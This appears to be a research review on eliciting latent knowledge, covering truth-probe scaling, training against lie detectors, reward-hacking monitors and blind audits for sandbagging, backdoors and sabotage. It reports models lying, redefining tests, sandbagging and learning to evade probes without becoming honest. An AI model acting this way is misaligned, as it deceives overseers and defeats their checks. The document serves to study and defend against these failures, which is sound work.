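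They also consider the easier target used in Liars' Bench, any statement the model believes to be false. They argue that detecting such statements would catch every case of strategic deception, along with many harmless falsehoods. That seems too strong, since an agent can mislead its user by leaving out a problem, as some agents in AgentDecept did.

Good labels for simple deception would be enough only if more serious deception works similarly inside the model. A detector can carry over to new cases only if they also contain something it responds to. That could be a feature that is active whenever the model says something false, or a written plan, which current models generally need for complicated deception. Smith and colleagues give a chess program as an example where no such feature need exist. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack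 for another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may find each move by searching through possible positions, without any part of it representing "discovered attack".

They think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models. Even if detectors trained on simple lies do work on strategic deception, a developer would need evidence of this before acting on an alarm. If a detector flags a model whose behaviour looks normal, the developer has to decide whether to pause deployment based on a method that nobody has tested on a confirmed case of strategic deception.

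## Whether a shift to human simulation would come gradually

A reporter that translates honestly for today's models might simulate humans when developers train it on a later one. If the change came gradually, developers might notice the first failures, measure how fast they were increasing and stop relying on the reporter in time. If it came abruptly, between one model and the next, developers would see no sign of it in earlier results. ARC's researchers fear an abrupt change, and they argued in their 2021 report for one way it could happen.

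### Why the change might be abrupt

Developers can penalize complicated reporters during training, hoping the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think this could work while the predictor is small, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about a scene, whereas a translator needs only rules for finding a few human concepts in the predictor's computation.

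Those rules may get longer as the predictor's model of the world gets richer. Working out how many people are in a room, for example, is fairly easy for a translator if the predictor represents rigid bodies, harder if it represents molecules or atoms, and harder still if it represents fields. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so its complexity stays the same. If the translator's complexity keeps growing, it will eventually exceed the simulator's.

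The costs in this table are invented. The translator costs $10\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the predictor's size in billions of parameters, and the simulator always costs 100.

| Size (billions) | Translator | Simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | Translator |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | Translator |
| 81 | 90 | 100 | Translator |
| 121 | 110 | 100 | Simulator |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | Simulator |

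The resources the translator needs rise smoothly with model size, but if training always picks the reporter that needs fewer, the answer about a flawlessly faked diamond changes abruptly from "gone" to "there" at 100 billion parameters. A developer who went straight from 25 billion to 400 billion would never test a model near that size. Training may also depend partly on luck, so near 100 billion some runs would produce a translator and others a simulator. Across many runs, the share of simulators would then rise gradually with model size, but a developer who trained one reporter per model would still see a sudden change.

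The two curves need not cross. Christiano and colleagues call the example of the room not particularly realistic and note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They think other mismatches could also make translation harder, though. They also consider penalizing computation time instead of complexity, since a translator can reuse the predictor's work while a simulator has to work out what a person would infer. If the simulator's penalty also rose with harder scenes, say to $100 + 15\sqrt{N}$, the translator in the table would have the lower penalty at every size. They reply that the training questions may not require difficult inference, in which case the simulator's penalty stays flat. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

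### Why truthfulness might slide instead

Humans lose the ability to check some answers sooner than others. An AI that can fake a camera image may not yet be able to fake a stone well enough to fool a jeweller. So the share of a reporter's answers that are true could fall gradually even if each answer flips from true to false in one step.

Suppose the vault's owner asks ten questions, such as whether the door is locked, whether anyone has entered and whether the stone is real. Each generation of the AI can create false appearances on more of these questions without people noticing, and the example assumes for simplicity that it does so whenever it can. The table compares a reporter that simulates humans from the start with one that switches from translation to simulation at generation 4.

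| Generation | Questions people can check | True answers, simulator from the start | True answers, switch at generation 4 | Score on checkable questions, either reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The first reporter's truthfulness gradually falls from 100% to 20%, though the reporter never changes. The second reporter gives six false answers at once in generation 4. A similar gradual decline could occur if training produced a separate reporter for each kind of question, each with its own crossing point.

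The developer sees only the last column, which is perfect throughout. Gradual change therefore gives no warning unless the developer has a way to detect false answers to questions that people cannot ordinarily check.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, builds the same problem into a toy model in which developers correct every failure they detect, so observed alignment is always 100%. The model starts with 15 corrected failures and 2 undetected ones, so its true alignment is 15/17, or about 88%. An audit that finds 80% of the undetected failures would give an estimate of 15/16.6, or about 90%. Canale proves that the result of such an audit is an upper limit on true alignment, provided the audit raises no false alarms. True alignment falls as the toy model grows, but only because Canale chose numbers that make undetected failures grow fastest.

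### What happens to probes as models grow

According to the cost argument, reading the truth from a model should eventually get harder as models grow, but so far it has mostly got easier. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, all of which had learned only to predict text. Their truth dataset contains pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. For example, one pair has Bruce Darnell serving in the United States Army in one statement and in the United States Marine Corps in the other.

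They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error on the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. The results lie close to the curve

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is again the size in billions. Each doubling in size lowers the error by about 14%. The other families follow curves of the same shape, with reductions of between 7% and 24% per doubling.

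The probe also needed fewer labels on larger models. To get halfway from chance to its lowest error, it needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest. A simple rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one, so this is a rough sign that translation became simpler as models grew within this range.

Translation could still get harder later. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that language models might become less comprehensible as they reached and passed human abilities. The statements in this dataset are facts that people have recorded in a public database, so a probe for human opinion would also score well on them. The results count against the idea that translation is already getting harder, but they don't show what happens once a model knows things that nobody has written down.

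In other studies, methods that read internal activations also worked better on larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes generalized to negated statements on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that a lie detector's score rose steadily from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

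Models' statements show no such regular trend. In *Lie to Me* (2026), size accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how faithfully 12 models' written reasoning reflected what had influenced their answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which also compared 12 models, found no consistent relation between size and the stability of beliefs. In *DeepSight* (2026), larger open models scored higher on three honesty benchmarks, averaging 0.47, 0.80 and 0.66, against 0.40, 0.67 and 0.56 for those of up to 30 billion parameters. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites an older result in the opposite direction, from a 2022 test of common human misconceptions on which a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million. The larger model repeated popular mistakes more often, which is a mild form of human simulation.

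Canale also experimented on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the amount of training needed to reduce false answers to a fixed target hardly changed with size. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Training that targeted the trigger needed only 128 to 256 examples to remove the backdoor, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Training fixed the faults that the experimenter could identify and mostly left the hidden one in place. In the same way, a reporter could keep a perfect score on checkable questions while its other answers got worse.

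### The apparent decline in Gemma 3

One set of experiments seemed to show that probes detect deception less well in larger models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on four Gemma 3 models. Every probe was almost perfect on ordinary responses. The researcher then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or Shakespeare, and the AUROC of the largest model's probe fell to about chance.

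He then trained new probes on ordinary responses plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. He did this only for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Parameters (billions) | Original probe, eight styles | Retested plain probe, four unseen styles | Probe with varied training, same four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.759 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
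| 12 | 0.609 | – | – |
| 27 | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

With varied training data, the probe did as well on the 27-billion-parameter model as on the smaller one, and the paper concludes that the decline was entirely an artefact of narrow training data. However, the plain probe had already recovered most of the loss in the retest, which the paper attributes, for the larger model, to a change from layer 27 to layer 34. The original probe averaged 0.485 on the four styles used in the retest, so about 0.44 of the total gain of 0.50 came before the researcher varied the training data. The decline does seem to be an artefact, but the choice of layer probably mattered more than the lack of variety.

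Two other findings are less reassuring. First, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained correct answers, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. On the two models he checked, the probe detected these just as well as real lies, so it was probably detecting the instruction. Second, different kinds of deception looked less alike in the larger models, a problem that varying the style did not test. A probe trained on role-play and tested on MASK, the benchmark of pressured lies, had AUROCs of 0.797, 0.854, 0.433 and 0.222 from the smallest model to the largest. When he retrained probes at the best layer for the new kind of deception, they still fell short of probes trained on that kind, by 0.336 on the 12-billion model and 0.425 on the 27-billion one.

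### Jumps that depend on the measure

Whether a trend looks smooth can depend on how researchers plot it. Wu and Wei's AUROCs seem to level off as models grow, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. When the same data are plotted as error (1 minus AUROC) on logarithmic axes, they fall in a straight line.

A strict pass mark can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose the chance that any one answer is true falls from 99% to 95%, 90% and 80% over four generations, and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten answers in a report are true then falls from 90% to 60%, 35% and 11%. Accuracy on single answers declines slowly, while the share of flawless reports drops sharply. Averaging has the opposite effect, and in the ten-question example it makes a series of sudden flips look like a gradual decline.

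*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) claims to have found a break at about 3.5 billion parameters. Across 63 models, scores on reasoning and truthfulness moved in opposite directions below that size and rose together above it. Ordinary loss curves did not show the change, so if the finding holds up, an important relationship can reverse while the usual measure of progress stays smooth. But the estimated location of the break ranges from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and data and architecture shift it. The opposing trend also disappeared when Amin adjusted for the models' width. Because the study uses public benchmark scores, it provides little evidence about what a reporter would do on questions without known answers. The reported change is also for the better, unlike a shift to human simulation.

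Developers can also mispredict a smooth trend. Canale proves that when several problems grow at different rates, measurements on small models underestimate the growth at large sizes, because the fastest-growing problem starts out too small to matter. Suppose the effort needed to keep a reporter truthful is $100\sqrt{N} + N^{1.5}$, another invented formula, where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. Quadrupling a model of 1 billion parameters roughly doubles the effort, while quadrupling one of 100 billion multiplies it by five.

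### What would count as an early warning

The most informative sign of human simulation would be a reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could detect it. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two situations with nearly identical actions and footage, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. Suppose a translator reports each kind 95% of the time, while a simulator reports the obvious kind 95% of the time and the hidden kind 5%. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is then 19 times as likely to be a simulator as a translator, if the two seemed equally likely beforehand.

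That calculation assumes the predictor represents the hidden tampering internally, so developers would first need evidence that its forecast depends on the tampering. They would also have to keep these pairs out of training, or the reporter might learn to look consistent on them. As with other staged tests, passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

Developers could also repeat the test with a weaker judge's labels on reporters of increasing size. If larger reporters copied more of the judge's mistakes, that would suggest a gradual move toward simulation. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reward models, which learn to predict a judge's preferences so that developers can use them to train another model. The simulated judge preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of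 the time. When the lie detector used for labelling caught at most 80% of lies, larger reward models were more likely to score an undetected lie above an honest answer.

However, the models trained with those rewards did not become more deceptive with size. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly attribute this to the larger models being less deceptive before the final stage of training. So a growing tendency to copy the judge's mistakes is a reason to investigate, but it need not mean the finished system is getting less honest.

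If translation became harder, that would be a weaker sign. Wu and Wei's curves, fitted to smaller models, predicted the next model's probe error to within 0.05 in 97% of cases, so an error well above the prediction would be unusual. Noisy labels or a change in architecture could also explain it, though. Another clue would be a growing advantage for more complicated probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that probes which multiply activations together beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points across several model sizes on a task that involved comparing tokens. A linear probe can therefore miss a lot of information, but the task was not about truth. Developers could learn almost nothing from a change in which layer works best, since in Gemma 3 the best layer moved back and forth with size and the estimates were very uncertain.

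The share of questions that people can still check is easier to track than any of these. It gives an upper bound on how many false answers could go unnoticed if the reporter is a human simulator, though developers can't tell from it which kind of reporter they have. In the vault example, up to six of the ten answers could be false and unnoticed by generation 4.

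## Whether training makes the gap between knowledge and reports adversarial

A detector that misses 1% of bad cases in a test may miss a much larger share in use if something keeps producing the kinds of cases it misses. The gap between what a model knows and what it reports is adversarial when whatever causes the gap also makes those cases more common.

### Three sources of the gap

The simplest cause of the gap is that nobody trained the model to report what it knows. A predictor trained only to forecast video has not learned to state where the diamond is, and there is no sign that the small language model that answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic problems was hiding anything. This kind of gap is not adversarial. A probe can still fail because the information is hard to find or because the probe tracks something that is only correlated with it, but its errors should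 be about as common in use as in tests on similar cases.

The gap can also arise because training rewarded reports that humans believe. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an awkward true one, the model learns to give the wrong answer. Such training is adversarial towards the raters because it favours whatever convinces them. It becomes adversarial towards a probe only if developers use the probe's readings to decide which answers to reward, because training then also favours whatever produces favourable readings.

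Finally, the model may pursue a goal that its developers would train away if they knew about it. It would then have a reason to mislead raters, probes and any other check it can anticipate, including checks that played no part in its training. A probe's good record on models with nothing to hide is weak evidence that it will work on this one. It still might, because a model with a reason to conceal something may not be able to.

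A model that has learned to please raters can behave just like one with an aim of its own. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. When a model is trained against a probe and the probe stops working, they avoid the usual word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal. They "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight.

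### How selection makes rare errors likely

Selection can make a gap adversarial even if nobody trained the model to please raters and it has no aim of its own. The SmartVault compares many plans and carries out the one with the best-looking forecast. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is bad, passes the detector and outscores every honest plan. If the search picks the best of $n$ independent plans, the chance that it picks a plan like this is

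$$1 - 0.999^n$$

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Improving it helps, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. If only 1 plan in 10,000 were bad and got past the detector, picking the best of 1,000 plans would select such a plan 9.5% of the time, and picking the best of 10,000 would select one 63% of the time.

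The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about scores. If bad plans that passed the detector scored no better than honest ones, the search would choose a bad plan roughly 1 time in 1,000, however many plans it compared. But in the vault, a fake could well score better, because a plan that replaces the camera's picture can show a perfect room, while an honest defence against thieves may leave a broken door in view. Christiano and colleagues point out that with a truthful reporter, developers could keep searching just as hard without giving the AI an incentive to undermine the sensors.

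Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, also involves selection. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) scored 256 responses at each of 400 steps in their coding experiments, or 102,400 per run. An undetected form of cheating that appeared in 1 response in 1,000 would turn up about 100 times even if it never became more common, and training would make it more likely each time it earned a high score.

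### A lie detector that helps to label the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful response and a deceptive response that contradicts the background. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive response is that everything has been working normally.

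They imagined two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheap ones prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it.

1. Train a probe to detect lies, using the correct labels for 5% of the examples.
2. Run the probe on the remaining examples. A truthful response is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1.
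3. Use these values to simulate which response in each pair a labeller would choose.
4. Train a language model on the choices.

Most of the experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave compared two methods for the last step. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question, and a second model trained on the labellers' choices scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the existing pairs and never generates its own responses. The table gives the share of lies for three of the trained models.

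| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of responses once the detector's sensitivity fell below about 70–75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

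The points show why a detector's average sensitivity can be misleading. If the detector catches a share $s$ of lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

$$2(1-s) - s = 2 - 3s$$

Telling the truth earns 1 point, so lying at random earns less whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a sensitivity of 70%, a random lie would lose 0.1 points on average. Models trained with GRPO at about that sensitivity still mostly lied, so their lies cannot have been a random sample. In this experiment and some of those below, some models stopped triggering the detector without becoming honest.

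Developers can also influence the outcome by penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour (KL regularization). With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of undetected lies after GRPO training was around 90% when the penalty was weak and almost zero when it was strong. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty keeps a model honest only if the model was honest to begin with, as these models largely were. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, since recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

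The experiment is designed to reward lying. In practice, cheap labellers might prefer the truth in many cases, and they would also judge usefulness, which this dataset doesn't measure. The exact point at which the model switches from honesty to deception probably depends on the data. A more accurate scoring model generally led to more deception at the same detector sensitivity, so better training methods could make the problem worse unless the detector also improved.

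### Detectors that score the model directly

Wong and colleagues studied reward hacking by giving Qwen3-4B three tasks with loopholes. A programming task let the model redefine the tests its code had to pass. A medical task gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The third task, writing short biographies, rewarded detail so heavily that making up facts increased the reward. The monitors were either probes or other language models acting as judges. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with the data in a different order each time.

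On the programming task, penalizing every response that a monitor flagged did not stop most runs from cheating. The researchers also simulated monitors by reversing a random 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. No response can reliably get past a monitor whose mistakes are random. Against the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating scored about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Average scores are less informative with a real monitor, because the monitor's mistakes follow patterns that training can exploit.

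A better design helped on the other two tasks. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When using probes, they discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them. On the medical task, the rate of agreement with wrong diagnoses was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, about the same as for a model trained without the loophole. On the biography task, the judge cut the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9.

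These results are encouraging for developers who know which loophole they are worried about, but they are less informative about latent knowledge. A model that rewrites a test is cheating, but it does not necessarily have a correct answer that it fails to report. Wong and colleagues also did not check whether the model knew which of its biographical facts were false.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to be honest. They fitted probes to distinguish lying from honesty, using examples in which models had followed instructions to do one or the other, and adjusted the model to lower the probes' scores for lying. After every adjustment, they updated the probes on the model's new activations. No human or AI judge rated the answers during training. They tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that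 pressures models to lie and checks whether their answers contradict what they say they believe at other times.

The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of probes, with no loss of general ability. In one example, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, while the retrained one objected that the claim was false. The improvement carried over from instructed lies to a different kind of pressure, which is a harder test than more examples of the same kind. However, Smith and colleagues' doubts about MASK still apply, and some of the gain may come from the model being less willing to play a part.

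Updating the probes seems to have been essential. In similar experiments on harmful answers, fixed probes soon gave nearly perfect scores to answers that were still harmful. Updated probes did reduce harm, but often by making the model write disrupted text or misread the request. For example, it answered a question about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probes' scores indicate only what to avoid, not what a good answer would be.

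Fel and colleagues ran a related experiment at Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in using models' internals. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target and told it not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles that were not in its training, it opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before any training and 99% after ordinary GRPO.

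The probe itself did not always stay accurate. Its balanced accuracy at recognising forbidden file access started at 0.98, and the next table shows what it was after 150 updates.

| How the probe's score entered training | Original probe | New probe fitted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only as part of the reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Training also adjusted the activations directly to lower the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

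A model can behave much better while the probe used to train it becomes nearly useless, and developers can fix this by fitting a new probe. Libon and colleagues likewise found that new probes detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 after training, about the same as before.

But fitting a new probe requires labelled examples. Fel and colleagues could see from the transcripts which file the model had opened, and Libon and colleagues knew which responses followed an instruction to lie. A developer who trains against a probe for facts that nobody can check has no such labels, so they could not measure the probe's decline or confidently repair it. The underlying problem is that many different rules can fit a limited set of labelled cases, and training then exploits whichever wrong rule the reward follows. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which rewards a model for factual claims that probes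 rate as correct, discusses this problem.

### Describing a better evaluator

Another approach leaves the flawed rewards in place and changes what the model learns from them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. They might describe the evaluator as someone who tends to accept false claims. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, and already knows enough to work out what a good evaluator would want.

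In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses on political topics that other prompts had slanted towards the left or the right, with each training prompt stating the slant. They then tested it with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. It gave even-handed answers to 64.8% of the pairs of opposing questions, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels made up for a little under half of the damage from the slanted data.

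The second experiment is closer to the problem of reports that humans believe. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to say whether it is right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point. Wrongly accepting it earns $s$ points, where $s$ measures how suggestible the evaluator is. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt stated its value. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with $s = 0$. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for the model trained without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine runs, of which six learned to use the label and three remained as sycophantic as before.

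Harris and colleagues call these proof-of-concept experiments. In the addition task, honesty already earned more than flattery whenever $s$ was below 1, so the model had met fairly strict evaluators and only had to continue the trend. In the political experiment, the model had not seen a neutral evaluator, but it had seen evaluators slanted in both directions, and neutrality lies between them.

Asking for truths that no evaluator can check is a much bigger step. A model told that its evaluator cannot be fooled might report what it knows, or it might simulate an extremely well-informed human. If the model has a goal that concealment serves, the label does not remove that goal. The model could learn what each label calls for and still mislead people when it mattered.

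### Detectors kept out of training

Many researchers prefer to keep detectors of internal states out of training and use them only to audit the finished model. They argue that ordinary training rewards outputs and puts little pressure on internal representations. Such training may teach a model to give the answers raters prefer, but it does not reward the model for making its knowledge harder for a probe to read, so a probe that had no influence on training should remain informative.

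Some evidence supports this. Fel and colleagues used DPO to make two models less harmful, with preferences based only on the text of the answers. The original harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.87 before this training and 0.86–0.87 after it. When they trained a model directly against a probe, the AUROC fell as low as 0.52. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also carry over to models trained on another model's outputs. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on artificial sequences, describes fine-tuning as suppressing behaviour quickly but changing representations slowly. That would leave time for a probe to find knowledge that a model no longer expresses.

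Probes can still drift when training applies little pressure. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that they drift as a model continues to train, and concluded that anyone who monitors a model during training has to recalibrate them. The type of training also matters. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), toxicity remained detectable after DPO but not after supervised fine-tuning, although newly trained probes recovered high accuracy. This kind of drift is not adversarial. Recalibration should correct it where people have labels, but without labels a developer may not notice it.

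Wong and colleagues' results are a more direct challenge. After they trained a model against one judge on the programming task, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. Keeping a detector out of training therefore gave only modest protection when it shared weaknesses with the detector used in training. All four judges were language models given the same prompt, so a probe might have lost less accuracy because it was a more independent check. This would need testing, since a probe and a judge that both learned from human labels may share the mistakes in those labels.

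Developers can also reintroduce selection through their own decisions. Suppose a detector misses 10% of dishonest models, and a developer whose training method always produces a dishonest model retrains from scratch whenever the detector raises an alarm. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and any model that passes is dishonest. The developer has selected a model that the detector misses, even though the detector never contributed to a reward. An alarm is most useful when developers find out what went wrong in training and fix it.

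The case for untouched detectors is therefore fairly good for a model that nobody trained to report. It is reasonable for a model that learned to please its raters, provided that the detector makes different mistakes from those raters and has little influence on which model is kept. It is weakest for a model with an aim of its own, because the pressure to conceal then does not come from the reward. The models in these experiments learned from rewards or labels that the researchers chose, and none of the studies established that a model was hiding something for a purpose of its own, so we can't assume that their success rates would hold for a model that is.

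## How reliable a method must be for auditing, training and decision support

Developers could use an elicitation method to audit a model, to decide which answers to reward in training, or to answer a question that somebody has to act on. A method that misses four lies in five may be good enough for an audit but useless for a decision. The uses differ in how many chances the method gets to catch a lie, how much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can correct it.

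### Auditing

Auditors check whether a model ever hides something. Developers may run only a few audits on each model, but one audit can cover thousands of conversations, and the auditors need to catch only one lie. A false alarm wastes the time they spend investigating it. A miss is worse because the developers may release the model, though they can withdraw it if they find the problem later.

A weak detector can therefore be useful. At its strictest threshold, the falsification probe in AgentDecept caught about 19% of falsifying runs. If a model lies ten times and the detector has an independent 19% chance of catching each lie, the chance of at least one catch is

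$$1 - 0.81^{10} \approx 0.88$$

This depends heavily on independence. A detector with the same average might catch every lie from 19% of deceptive models and none from the rest, so further attempts would add nothing. Or it might catch 38% of the lies from half the deceptive models and none from the other half. The last column below assumes that one model in ten is deceptive and that auditors correctly dismiss every false alarm.

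| How the misses arise | Caught in 1 attempt | Caught in 10 | Caught in 100 | Chance that a model is deceptive after passing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each lie | 19% | 88% | Almost 100% | 1.3% |
| Half of deceptive models use a blind spot | 19% | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| All of a model's lies share one fate | 19% | 19% | 19% | 8.3% |

Auditors who know only the 19% average cannot tell which row applies to them.

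*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five auditing techniques that used only prompts and outputs on models trained to serve a particular party's interests under certain conditions. The techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time at three levels of prior information, even when the auditors knew the triggering condition. When the auditors also knew whom the model served, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 70% of test conversations, although the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers even without the training. Repeating the earlier audits would not have helped, because the auditors were not asking about the right party.

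An alarm alone can't decide an audit either. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a hundred honest conversations produce at least one alarm about 63% of the time. Auditors have to treat the alarm as a lead and look for confirming evidence.

### Blind audits in 2025 and 2026

In a blind audit, one team prepares models with known faults and another team looks for the faults without knowing what they are. Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit in 2025, using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, which they had also trained it to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

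Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that later played the same game. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these success rates may be too high.

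*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared three harmless models and two sandbaggers, which did badly on evaluations unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. It also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. Probes had correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also set them off, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

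The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on it, but the auditors ran out of time to try this everywhere, and it sometimes improved harmless models too. Developers can use this training to remove sandbagging wherever somebody can write a correct answer, but they lack the correct answer when eliciting latent knowledge.

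An easier audit went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to avoid detection, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because a few damning transcripts were obscured by the rest, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the damning ones by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

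### Whether white-box tools helped the auditors

White-box tools read or alter a model's activations, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. AuditBench compares them on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator made a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied pieces of text, which the target continues outside its usual chat format. The effect of the white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. On models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had only mild training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.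 On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the average by 3 to 4 points. The investigator sometimes ignored useful output or wasted time on false leads.

Evidence too weak to prove a bias can still help an audit by suggesting what to ask. In one case, a model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people may be able to interpret, revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias was plain, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But a good black-box tool found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

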